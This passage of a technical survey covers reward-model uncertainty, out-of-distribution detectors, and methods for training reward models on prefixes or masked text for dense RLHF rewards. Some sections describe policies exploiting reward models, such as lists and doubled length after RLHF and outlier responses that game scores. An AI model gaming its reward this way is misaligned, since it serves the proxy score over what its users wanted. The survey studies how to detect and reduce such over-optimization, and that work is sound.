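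Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preference data. They used reward models to choose the best of many summaries, then had a larger reward model judge the choices. Summaries chosen by an ensemble of models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. But after RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries also doubled in length. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so disagreement between them could not reveal the errors.

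Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can make the same extrapolation error. Disagreement among members is therefore good evidence that a score is unreliable, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is sound. This limitation is serious for masked or truncated text, because five reward models may all treat a row of blanks as a formatting fault or mark down a summary that stops after "for".

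More recent work examines which uncertainty estimates are reliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that a standard reward model provides no uncertainty estimate, and that penalising variance helps only if the variance reflects how much the model doesn't know. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods on reward models built from Qwen3: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian final layer. No method was best throughout. The model's size and starting point mattered most, and several methods improved when they started from a model already trained on preferences.

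The Bayesian method is interesting for prefixes because it needs only one reward model. Its uncertainty is

√( hᵀ H⁻¹ h ), with H = λI + sum over training pairs of (h_winner − h_loser)(h_winner − h_loser)ᵀ

Here h is the network's internal state at the last token, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty is high when h points in a direction along which winners and losers seldom differed. Winners and losers are all finished responses, so if the network represents "unfinished" as a separate direction, prefixes should get high uncertainty. The check would also take little compute, since one pass covers every prefix. But *RewardUQ* tested it only on complete responses and without reinforcement learning. The ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues and of Eisenstein and colleagues also used only complete responses.

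### Detecting text unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors try to recognise unfamiliar input directly. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted a detector from image classification that uses only the scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses:

energy = −log( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

An energy-based detector gives each text an energy score, and a high score is meant to indicate unfamiliar text. One study tested such a detector on a reward model for English summaries by translating the summaries into French, Spanish and German. Translation lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Given one translated and one original example, the detector gave the translated one the higher energy 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly,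 the detector misclassified 71% of the other.

A more basic problem with the formula is that energy is high whenever both scores are low. The detector therefore flags two poor but ordinary responses and passes an unfinished response that the reward model overrates. Adding 2 to every score for a prompt also lowers the energy by 2, although preference training depends only on the differences between scores.

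LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words, so their test is the closest of these to altered text. The detector worked better when the damage was heavy, which lowered both the reward model's accuracy and its confidence. When the damage was light, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. Removing one phrase from a response is probably closer to light damage, but the test mixed deletions with other changes and did not include truncated responses or gaps marked with filler.

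Other detectors measure distance inside the network. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to keep only information that predicts preferences, then record where the starting policy's responses fall in its internal space. The distance of a new response from that cloud is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the centre of the cloud and Σ describes its spread in each direction. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model consistently lay far out. Miao and colleagues flag a response as an outlier if a distance that large would have a probability below 1% within the cloud, and they use the share of outliers to monitor training.

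Their work concerns complete responses. This detector might flag nearly every prefix, because the cloud contains only finished text. Those flags would be correct but not useful, since a method that scores every prefix has to separate the less reliable scores from the rest. A cloud built from prefixes of similar length would give a fairer comparison, although a prefix can be typical of its length and still have an arbitrary score.

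To test whether any of these signals works on altered text, one can compute it for the 100 altered texts in the sampled-completion check and see whether the gap between a text's score and the average score of its completions grows with the signal. If it does, the signal, which takes less compute, can be used to choose which texts to check with sampled completions. Xu and colleagues built a similar system for complete responses, in which a preference model compares two responses and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. Doubtful pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower judge. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs in RewardBench to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for the same number of random pairs and 92.3% for all pairs. The benefit was smaller in training. With about 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, the policy's win rate on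 Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random selection and 28.1% without the judge. For altered text, sampled completions could replace the judge. If a detector flagged 10 of 100 subsets, checking them would take 80 completions instead of 800.

### Penalising unfamiliar text can increase credit

Several methods lower the reward for unfamiliar text instead of only detecting it. Miao and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with D². *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lowers the estimated value of tokens that the data-generating policy would not have produced, so that the trained policy avoids them and the reward model does not score text that contains them.

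Both approaches address policy drift in complete responses. Like the KL penalty, they cannot stop the training method itself from creating unfamiliar text. A test of individual tokens would also miss truncation, because every token in a prefix may be one the policy would normally write, with only the early stop being unusual.

Penalizing doubtful scores can make credit assignment worse. Lowering the score of a doubtful complete response is cautious because it reduces the policy's reward. But lowering the score of a response with a sentence removed raises that sentence's credit, and the less reliable the reward model's score for the altered text, the larger the penalty and the increase in credit. In the filler example, the egg answer scores 3 and the version with blanks in place of C scores 1, so C's credit is 2. If a detector correctly flags the blanks and subtracts 1 point, C's credit rises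 to 3, the whole score of the answer.

Most of the penalty cancels for prefixes, but a penalty on all unfinished text acts like the constant offset discussed earlier and can favour short answers.

It is safer to rely less on a doubtful score. For example, SCAR could give its credits less weight when the subset scores for a response look unreliable, so that more of the reward arrives at the last token. The total reward would stay the same, and training would rely more on the one score that the reward model was trained to produce.

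## Experiments that retrain reward models on partial text

Relying less on doubtful scores limits the damage they do but doesn't improve them. Several groups have tried to improve the scores by training reward models on partial text. Nearly all the reward-model results below come from decoding-time search, so they show whether the new scores help to choose the next words, not whether the scores work as a training reward.

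### Prefixes that inherit their response's label

The simplest scheme is PARGS, which Rashid and colleagues proposed alongside their proof that full-text training leaves prefix scores open. It cuts both responses in a comparison to the same length and assumes that the winner's prefix is the better one:

loss at length i = −log σ( r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser) )

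For summaries, an existing full-text reward model was trained for one more pass on a random sample of prefixes. During decoding, the retrained model scored the language model's ten most likely next tokens at each step.

The baseline is ARGS, which decodes in a similar way but uses a full-text reward model. Rashid and colleagues also ran a greedy version of PARGS, because ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token while PARGS samples. A separate full-text reward model scored 100 responses per method.

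| Task | Unguided | ARGS (greedy) | PARGS (greedy) | PARGS (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| Instructions (UltraFeedback) | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On summaries, PARGS leads ARGS by 0.79 points, but 0.30 of that comes from sampling, so the remaining 0.49 is the fairer estimate of what retraining added. On dialogue, retraining made no difference to greedy decoding, and the sampled version's lead of 0.09 is well within the standard errors of about 0.19. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS on 73% of summaries, but on dialogue it preferred PARGS 49% of the time and ARGS 40%.

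The gain on summaries also shrank when Rashid and colleagues changed models. In their later paper, they used Llama 3.2 1B as both the language model and the starting point for the reward model, and measured 1.56 (standard error 0.19) for PARGS and 1.46 (standard error 0.16) for ARGS.

These comparisons are sensitive to tuning. In a separate test on summaries, raising the reward multiplier from 0.5 to 1.5 increased PARGS's score from −0.02 to 3.88, a far larger change than any gap between the two methods.

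Rashid and colleagues also tried English-to-German translation, using a dataset of machine translations that people had corrected, with the corrected version as the winner. Inherited labels suit this data unusually well because they start to matter only where the two versions diverge, which is usually where the mistake is. Before that point, the prefixes are identical, so they get the same score and the loss has no effect. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, the unguided model scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4, and greedy PARGS 33.2. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 3.5, so the order could be due to chance.

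PARGS's reward on summaries rose as the sample of prefix pairs grew to twice the size of the original dataset, then fell slightly. With as many pairs as the original dataset, the reward was 1.64, barely above ARGS. It was 2.32 with 1.5 times as many pairs, 2.36 with twice as many, and 2.23 with three times as many. Each dataset's worth of pairs took about an hour on four GPUs.

Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability PARGS gives token i is proportional to the ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for text of i tokens and one for text of i − 1 tokens. Each length has its own objective, so the objective changes at every token during decoding, and PARGS does not reproduce the policy that RLHF would give. They accept this mismatch because the exact sums for a single RLHF policy are too large to compute.

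The main weakness of the scheme is that partial text takes the label of the full response. Suppose a 200-token answer on boiling eggs is sound until token 150, where it advises leaving the egg in the hot pan, and loses for that reason. PARGS can cut the answer anywhere, and about three-quarters of the possible cuts give a sound opening that is labelled as losing. If the same opening also appeared in many winning answers, the labels would average out to the opening's true chance of winning. But preference datasets often hold only two responses per prompt, so the averaging depends on what the network generalises from other prompts.

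### Dropping some pairs and weighting the rest

Xie and colleagues address the label problem in a method called SP-PRM. They draw up to ten random cuts from each comparison, then ask a reference model, which is an ordinary full-text reward model, to score both prefixes. If it scores the loser's prefix at least as high as the winner's, they drop the pair. They weight the others by the reference model's confidence:

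loss = −w · log σ( r(winner's prefix) − r(loser's prefix) )

w = 1 / H, with H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) and p = σ(reference model's score gap)

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which is highest when the two prefixes score the same. The weight is 1.4 for a pair with almost no score gap, 1.7 for a gap of 1, 5.2 for a gap of 3, and 58 for a gap of 6. Because the weight has no upper limit, a few pairs with very large gaps can dominate training. Xie and colleagues' own measurements showed that large gaps between prefixes often don't mean the rankings are reliable.

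The reference model ranks any two prefixes in one fixed order, and the filter removes every label that contradicts that order. Suppose the reference model prefers opening A to a rival opening, although responses that begin with A win only 44% of the time. The filter keeps that 44% and discards the rest, so A always wins in the remaining data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the retrained model would copy the reference model's ranking of prefixes, including its mistakes. Any correction has to come from generalisation. Openings that the labels support survive the filter more often, so they have more influence on the retrained model. Part of the benefit may also come from passing on a larger model's judgement, since in one of the experiments the reference model had 7 billion parameters and the retrained one had 2 billion.

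Even so, the filter helped in practice. The table shows results on HH-RLHF with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model. "Labels only" means training without the reference model, using essentially the PARGS loss. The last three columns give the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unguided model's.

| Search method | Reward, original | Reward, labels only | Reward, SP-PRM | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, labels only | GPT-4, SP-PRM |
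|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.60 | 56.3% | 46.0% | 57.0% |
| Chunks of 30 tokens | 3.09 | 3.08 | 3.19 | 68.0% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| Segments of varying length | 2.74 | 2.92 | 3.01 | 62.3% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Best of 16 responses | 3.03 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 69.0% | 64.3% | 67.0% |
| Best of 64 responses | 3.26 | 2.95 | 3.04 | 71.7% | 67.0% | 77.7% |

SP-PRM did better than the original reward model, by GPT-4's figures, in 11 of 12 combinations of language model and search method, though many of the differences are small. Training on inherited labels alone did better than the original in just one case. That result is evidence against PARGS on dialogue, where Rashid and colleagues had also found almost no gain.

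The output also became repetitive without the reference model. When asked how to scramble eggs with tomatoes, the language model produced instructions that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." A reward model that has learned only which openings tend to belong to preferred responses may have lost some of its ability to measure the quality of the text it is scoring.

Unlike the other searches, best-of-16 selection tests whether retraining damaged the reward model's judgement of complete text, because the model ranks 16 finished responses and never scores a prefix. The fall in reward from 3.03 to 2.89 after retraining is mostly an artefact of how Xie and colleagues measure reward. They use the same full-text model that the original method uses to choose. That model picks the response it scores highest, so no other model choosing from the same 16 responses can get a higher reward.

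SP-PRM also raised the best-of-16 reward on other tasks, from 0.60 to 0.67 on summaries with a 1-billion-parameter language model and from 0.52 to 0.85 on grade-school maths (GSM8K). Neither increase would be possible with identical candidates and the same scorer, so the candidates or the scorer must have differed.

Accuracy on maths does not depend on the scorer, and it shows no sign that retraining harmed the scoring of complete text. With best-of-16 selection, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 65.5% with the smaller language model and from 70.5% to 72.5% with the larger. The gain was larger in token-by-token search, where the smaller model's accuracy was 45.5% with the original reward model and 52.5% with SP-PRM. Both were below the 54.0% it reached without guidance.

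### Training towards the best continuation

The later paper by Rashid and colleagues drops inherited labels. Its method, FaRMA, trains the score of a prefix to equal the score of the best complete response that could follow. Searching all continuations is impossible, so FaRMA imposes a condition that involves only the next token. Training alternates between two losses:

loss (a) = −log σ( V(winner) − V(loser) )

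loss (b) = ½ · [ V(prefix) − highest V(prefix + one more token) ]²

Loss (a) is ordinary preference training on complete responses. Loss (b) uses prefixes of winning responses, without preference labels, and pulls the score of each prefix towards the score of its best one-token extension. If these two scores are equal for every prefix, all the prefixes along the best path have the same score as the complete response at its end.

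Finding the best extension with an ordinary reward model would take one call for every token in the vocabulary. FaRMA has a different output layer that scores every possible next token at once, much as a language model gives every token a probability. For summaries, Rashid and colleagues alternated five times between the two losses, with 8,000 examples in each phase.

The maximum score over a whole vocabulary tends to be an overestimate. Suppose 100,000 next tokens are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will then be about 2.2 points too high, and loss (b) passes that error back to the prefix. This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and most tokens are plainly bad. But loss (b) trains only on prefixes of winning responses, so the data provide little information about the scores of tokens that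 lead away from them.

Rashid and colleagues compared FaRMA with other methods on 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses. One of these methods was controlled decoding, which trains the score of a prefix towards the average score of sampled completions.

| Method | Target for prefix scores | Reward, summaries | Time, summaries | Reward, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | 0.98 | 2 min | 1.18 |
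| Controlled decoding | average completion | 1.15 | 29 min | 1.24 |
| ARGS | none | 1.46 | 32 min | 1.41 |
| PARGS | inherited label | 1.56 | 31 min | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | best continuation | 2.05 | 5 min | 1.80 |
| PPO | – (trains the policy) | 2.05 | 2 min | 1.92 |

FaRMA's lead over PARGS is about twice its standard error on summaries but smaller than its standard error on dialogue. The output layer saves time by reducing the number of reward model calls. FaRMA made 53 calls per summary, compared with 584 for PARGS.

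Differences in the output layer also make the training targets harder to compare. FaRMA adds rewards to the whole vocabulary before it narrows the candidates, whereas PARGS scores only the candidates that the language model ranks highest. Some of FaRMA's gain may therefore come from its wider search. Training FaRMA's architecture with the PARGS loss would separate the effect of the search from that of the target.

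Controlled decoding did worse than ARGS here and on all three tasks in the PARGS paper. This is odd, because controlled decoding has a sensible training target for partial text and ARGS has none. One possible reason is that a single token rarely changes the average outcome much, so scores trained towards that average differ little between candidates and steer the language model only weakly. A larger multiplier on the scores might compensate. The average may still be a good target for training a policy, where credit assignment depends on small, accurate differences.

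### Prefix scores from a preference-trained language model

Another way to get prefix scores is to replace the reward model. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an implicit reward model, whose score comes from the probabilities of a preference-trained language model. Its training data contain only complete responses, but it can't assign arbitrary prefix scores as in Theorem 1, because a language model's probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all complete responses that begin with it. The scores of all complete responses therefore determine the prefix scores. Each prefix score equals the target that the KL penalty in RLHF leads to, which lies between the average score of the continuations and the best one. The prefix scores are only as reliable as the scores of complete responses, and preference training covers very few of those directly.

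TreeBoN generates 128 partial responses, keeps the best quarter, continues each in four ways, and repeats this until the responses are complete. A full-text reward model then selects the final response. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the results against those of ordinary best-of-128 selection, which generates the same number of tokens.

| Model that scores the partial responses | Up to 192 tokens | 384 | 576 | 768 |
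|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Implicit reward model | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |

These win rates have standard errors of about 3 points. With the full-text reward model, discarding weak partial responses early barely helped, as expected if its scores for partial responses poorly predict its scores for finished ones. The implicit model helped a lot on shorter responses, but not at 768 tokens. A second implicit model did better at that length, with a win rate of 58.2%.

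Qiu and colleagues sum one term per token, weighting early tokens more heavily, which departs from that target. The unweighted sum did about as well, at 61.5% against 62.1% for responses of up to 384 tokens. Qiu and colleagues warn that the scores can only compare responses of the same length and that a poorly trained model would score prefixes poorly. They leave open the question of how to score partial responses accurately. Implicit models also performed poorly on paraphrases in tests by Razin and colleagues, so their rewards may become unreliable once a policy starts to write in new ways.

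### Masked copies with the original label

All these schemes deal with prefixes. The closest experiment for text with gaps in the middle is Counterfactual Training, which Hase and colleagues tested on text classifiers. They double each training batch by adding a masked copy of every text. Each copy keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

With BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. Accuracy on complete text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The loss is small, but a classifier that sorts texts into a few categories may have more spare capacity for the extra task than a reward model that has to rank similar answers.

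Retraining also changed how important tokens appeared to be. Hase and colleagues searched for the tokens whose removal most reduced a classifier's confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the removals found by random search lowered an ordinary classifier's confidence by 55.8 points but a retrained one's by only 31.6. On SNLI the drops were similar, at 87.4 and 84.6 points. If reward models behave like the BoolQ classifiers, a good part of the credit that subset queries assign could be a reaction to gaps in the text. But the training itself could also explain the BoolQ result, because masked copies with unchanged labels teach a classifier to keep its answer when evidence disappears, which would make tokens look less important.

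Whether the original label suits a response that has lost its key sentence depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the score should rate only the remaining text, the label is wrong, because no judge should prefer the egg answer without its cold water step to a sound alternative.

The label is fine for training a reward model to estimate, from the fragments, how likely the original response was to win. For the egg answer without sentence B, this estimate matches the average that follows Bayes' rule, which left B with little credit.

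The prediction works best when the data contain close contrasts. If two answers differ only in the boiling time, seven minutes in the winner and twelve in the loser, masking the number makes them identical. The loss then pushes their shared score neither up nor down, and the number correctly gets all the credit. Real pairs of responses usually differ throughout, so the network can recognise the winner from its remaining words and learn to score it highly whatever is missing. The key sentence then gets almost no credit.

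One could avoid this by training on the average score of sampled completions instead of the label. A full-text reward model can score the completions once, before training starts, so the scoring isn't repeated at every policy update. The masks should also resemble those used by the method that will use the scores. Hase and colleagues remove at least half of the tokens at random, while a subset query in SCAR often blanks out a single phrase or sentence.

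### From decoding to policy training

The schemes differ mainly in what a partial score is meant to predict.

| Scheme | Intended meaning of the score | Added training work | Effect on complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARGS | chance that the prefix belongs to the preferred response | one pass over 1.5 to 2 datasets' worth of prefix pairs | unknown |
| SP-PRM | the same, limited to pairs on which a reference model agrees | about 290,000 prefix pairs for dialogue, each scored by the reference model | GPT-4 favoured it in 3 of 4 best-of-N tests on dialogue |
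| FaRMA | score of the best continuation | a second loss and a new output layer | unknown, but loss (a) still trains on complete text |
| Counterfactual Training | label of the original text, given what remains | twice as much text per batch | 0.7 points less accuracy (classifiers) |

None of these experiments requires new human labels, and compute is not a serious obstacle. FaRMA's reward model for summaries took 70 minutes to train on four GPUs, while the full-text reward model for ARGS took 90 minutes on the same hardware.

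Decoding is an easier test than policy training in one important respect, because it never compares prefixes of different lengths, whereas RED does. The losses of PARGS and SP-PRM don't compare them either. A simple change, cutting the winner and the loser at separate random points, would make scores at different lengths comparable. Loss (b) in FaRMA already does this, but a score for the best continuation gives no token positive credit, so FaRMA's success in decoding is weak evidence of its value for dense rewards.

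Some experiments have trained policies with models that learned from partial text, such as Nikulkov's frozen value model and Wu and colleagues' process reward model. Neither experiment tests the schemes in the table as a source of dense rewards in RLHF.

RED would be convenient for that test. One run would take its prefix scores from the original reward model and another from a retrained copy, while the original model scored the finished responses in both runs. Each response would then get the same total reward in either run, apart from a constant for each prompt, so a consistent difference between the trained policies would have to come from the prefix scores.
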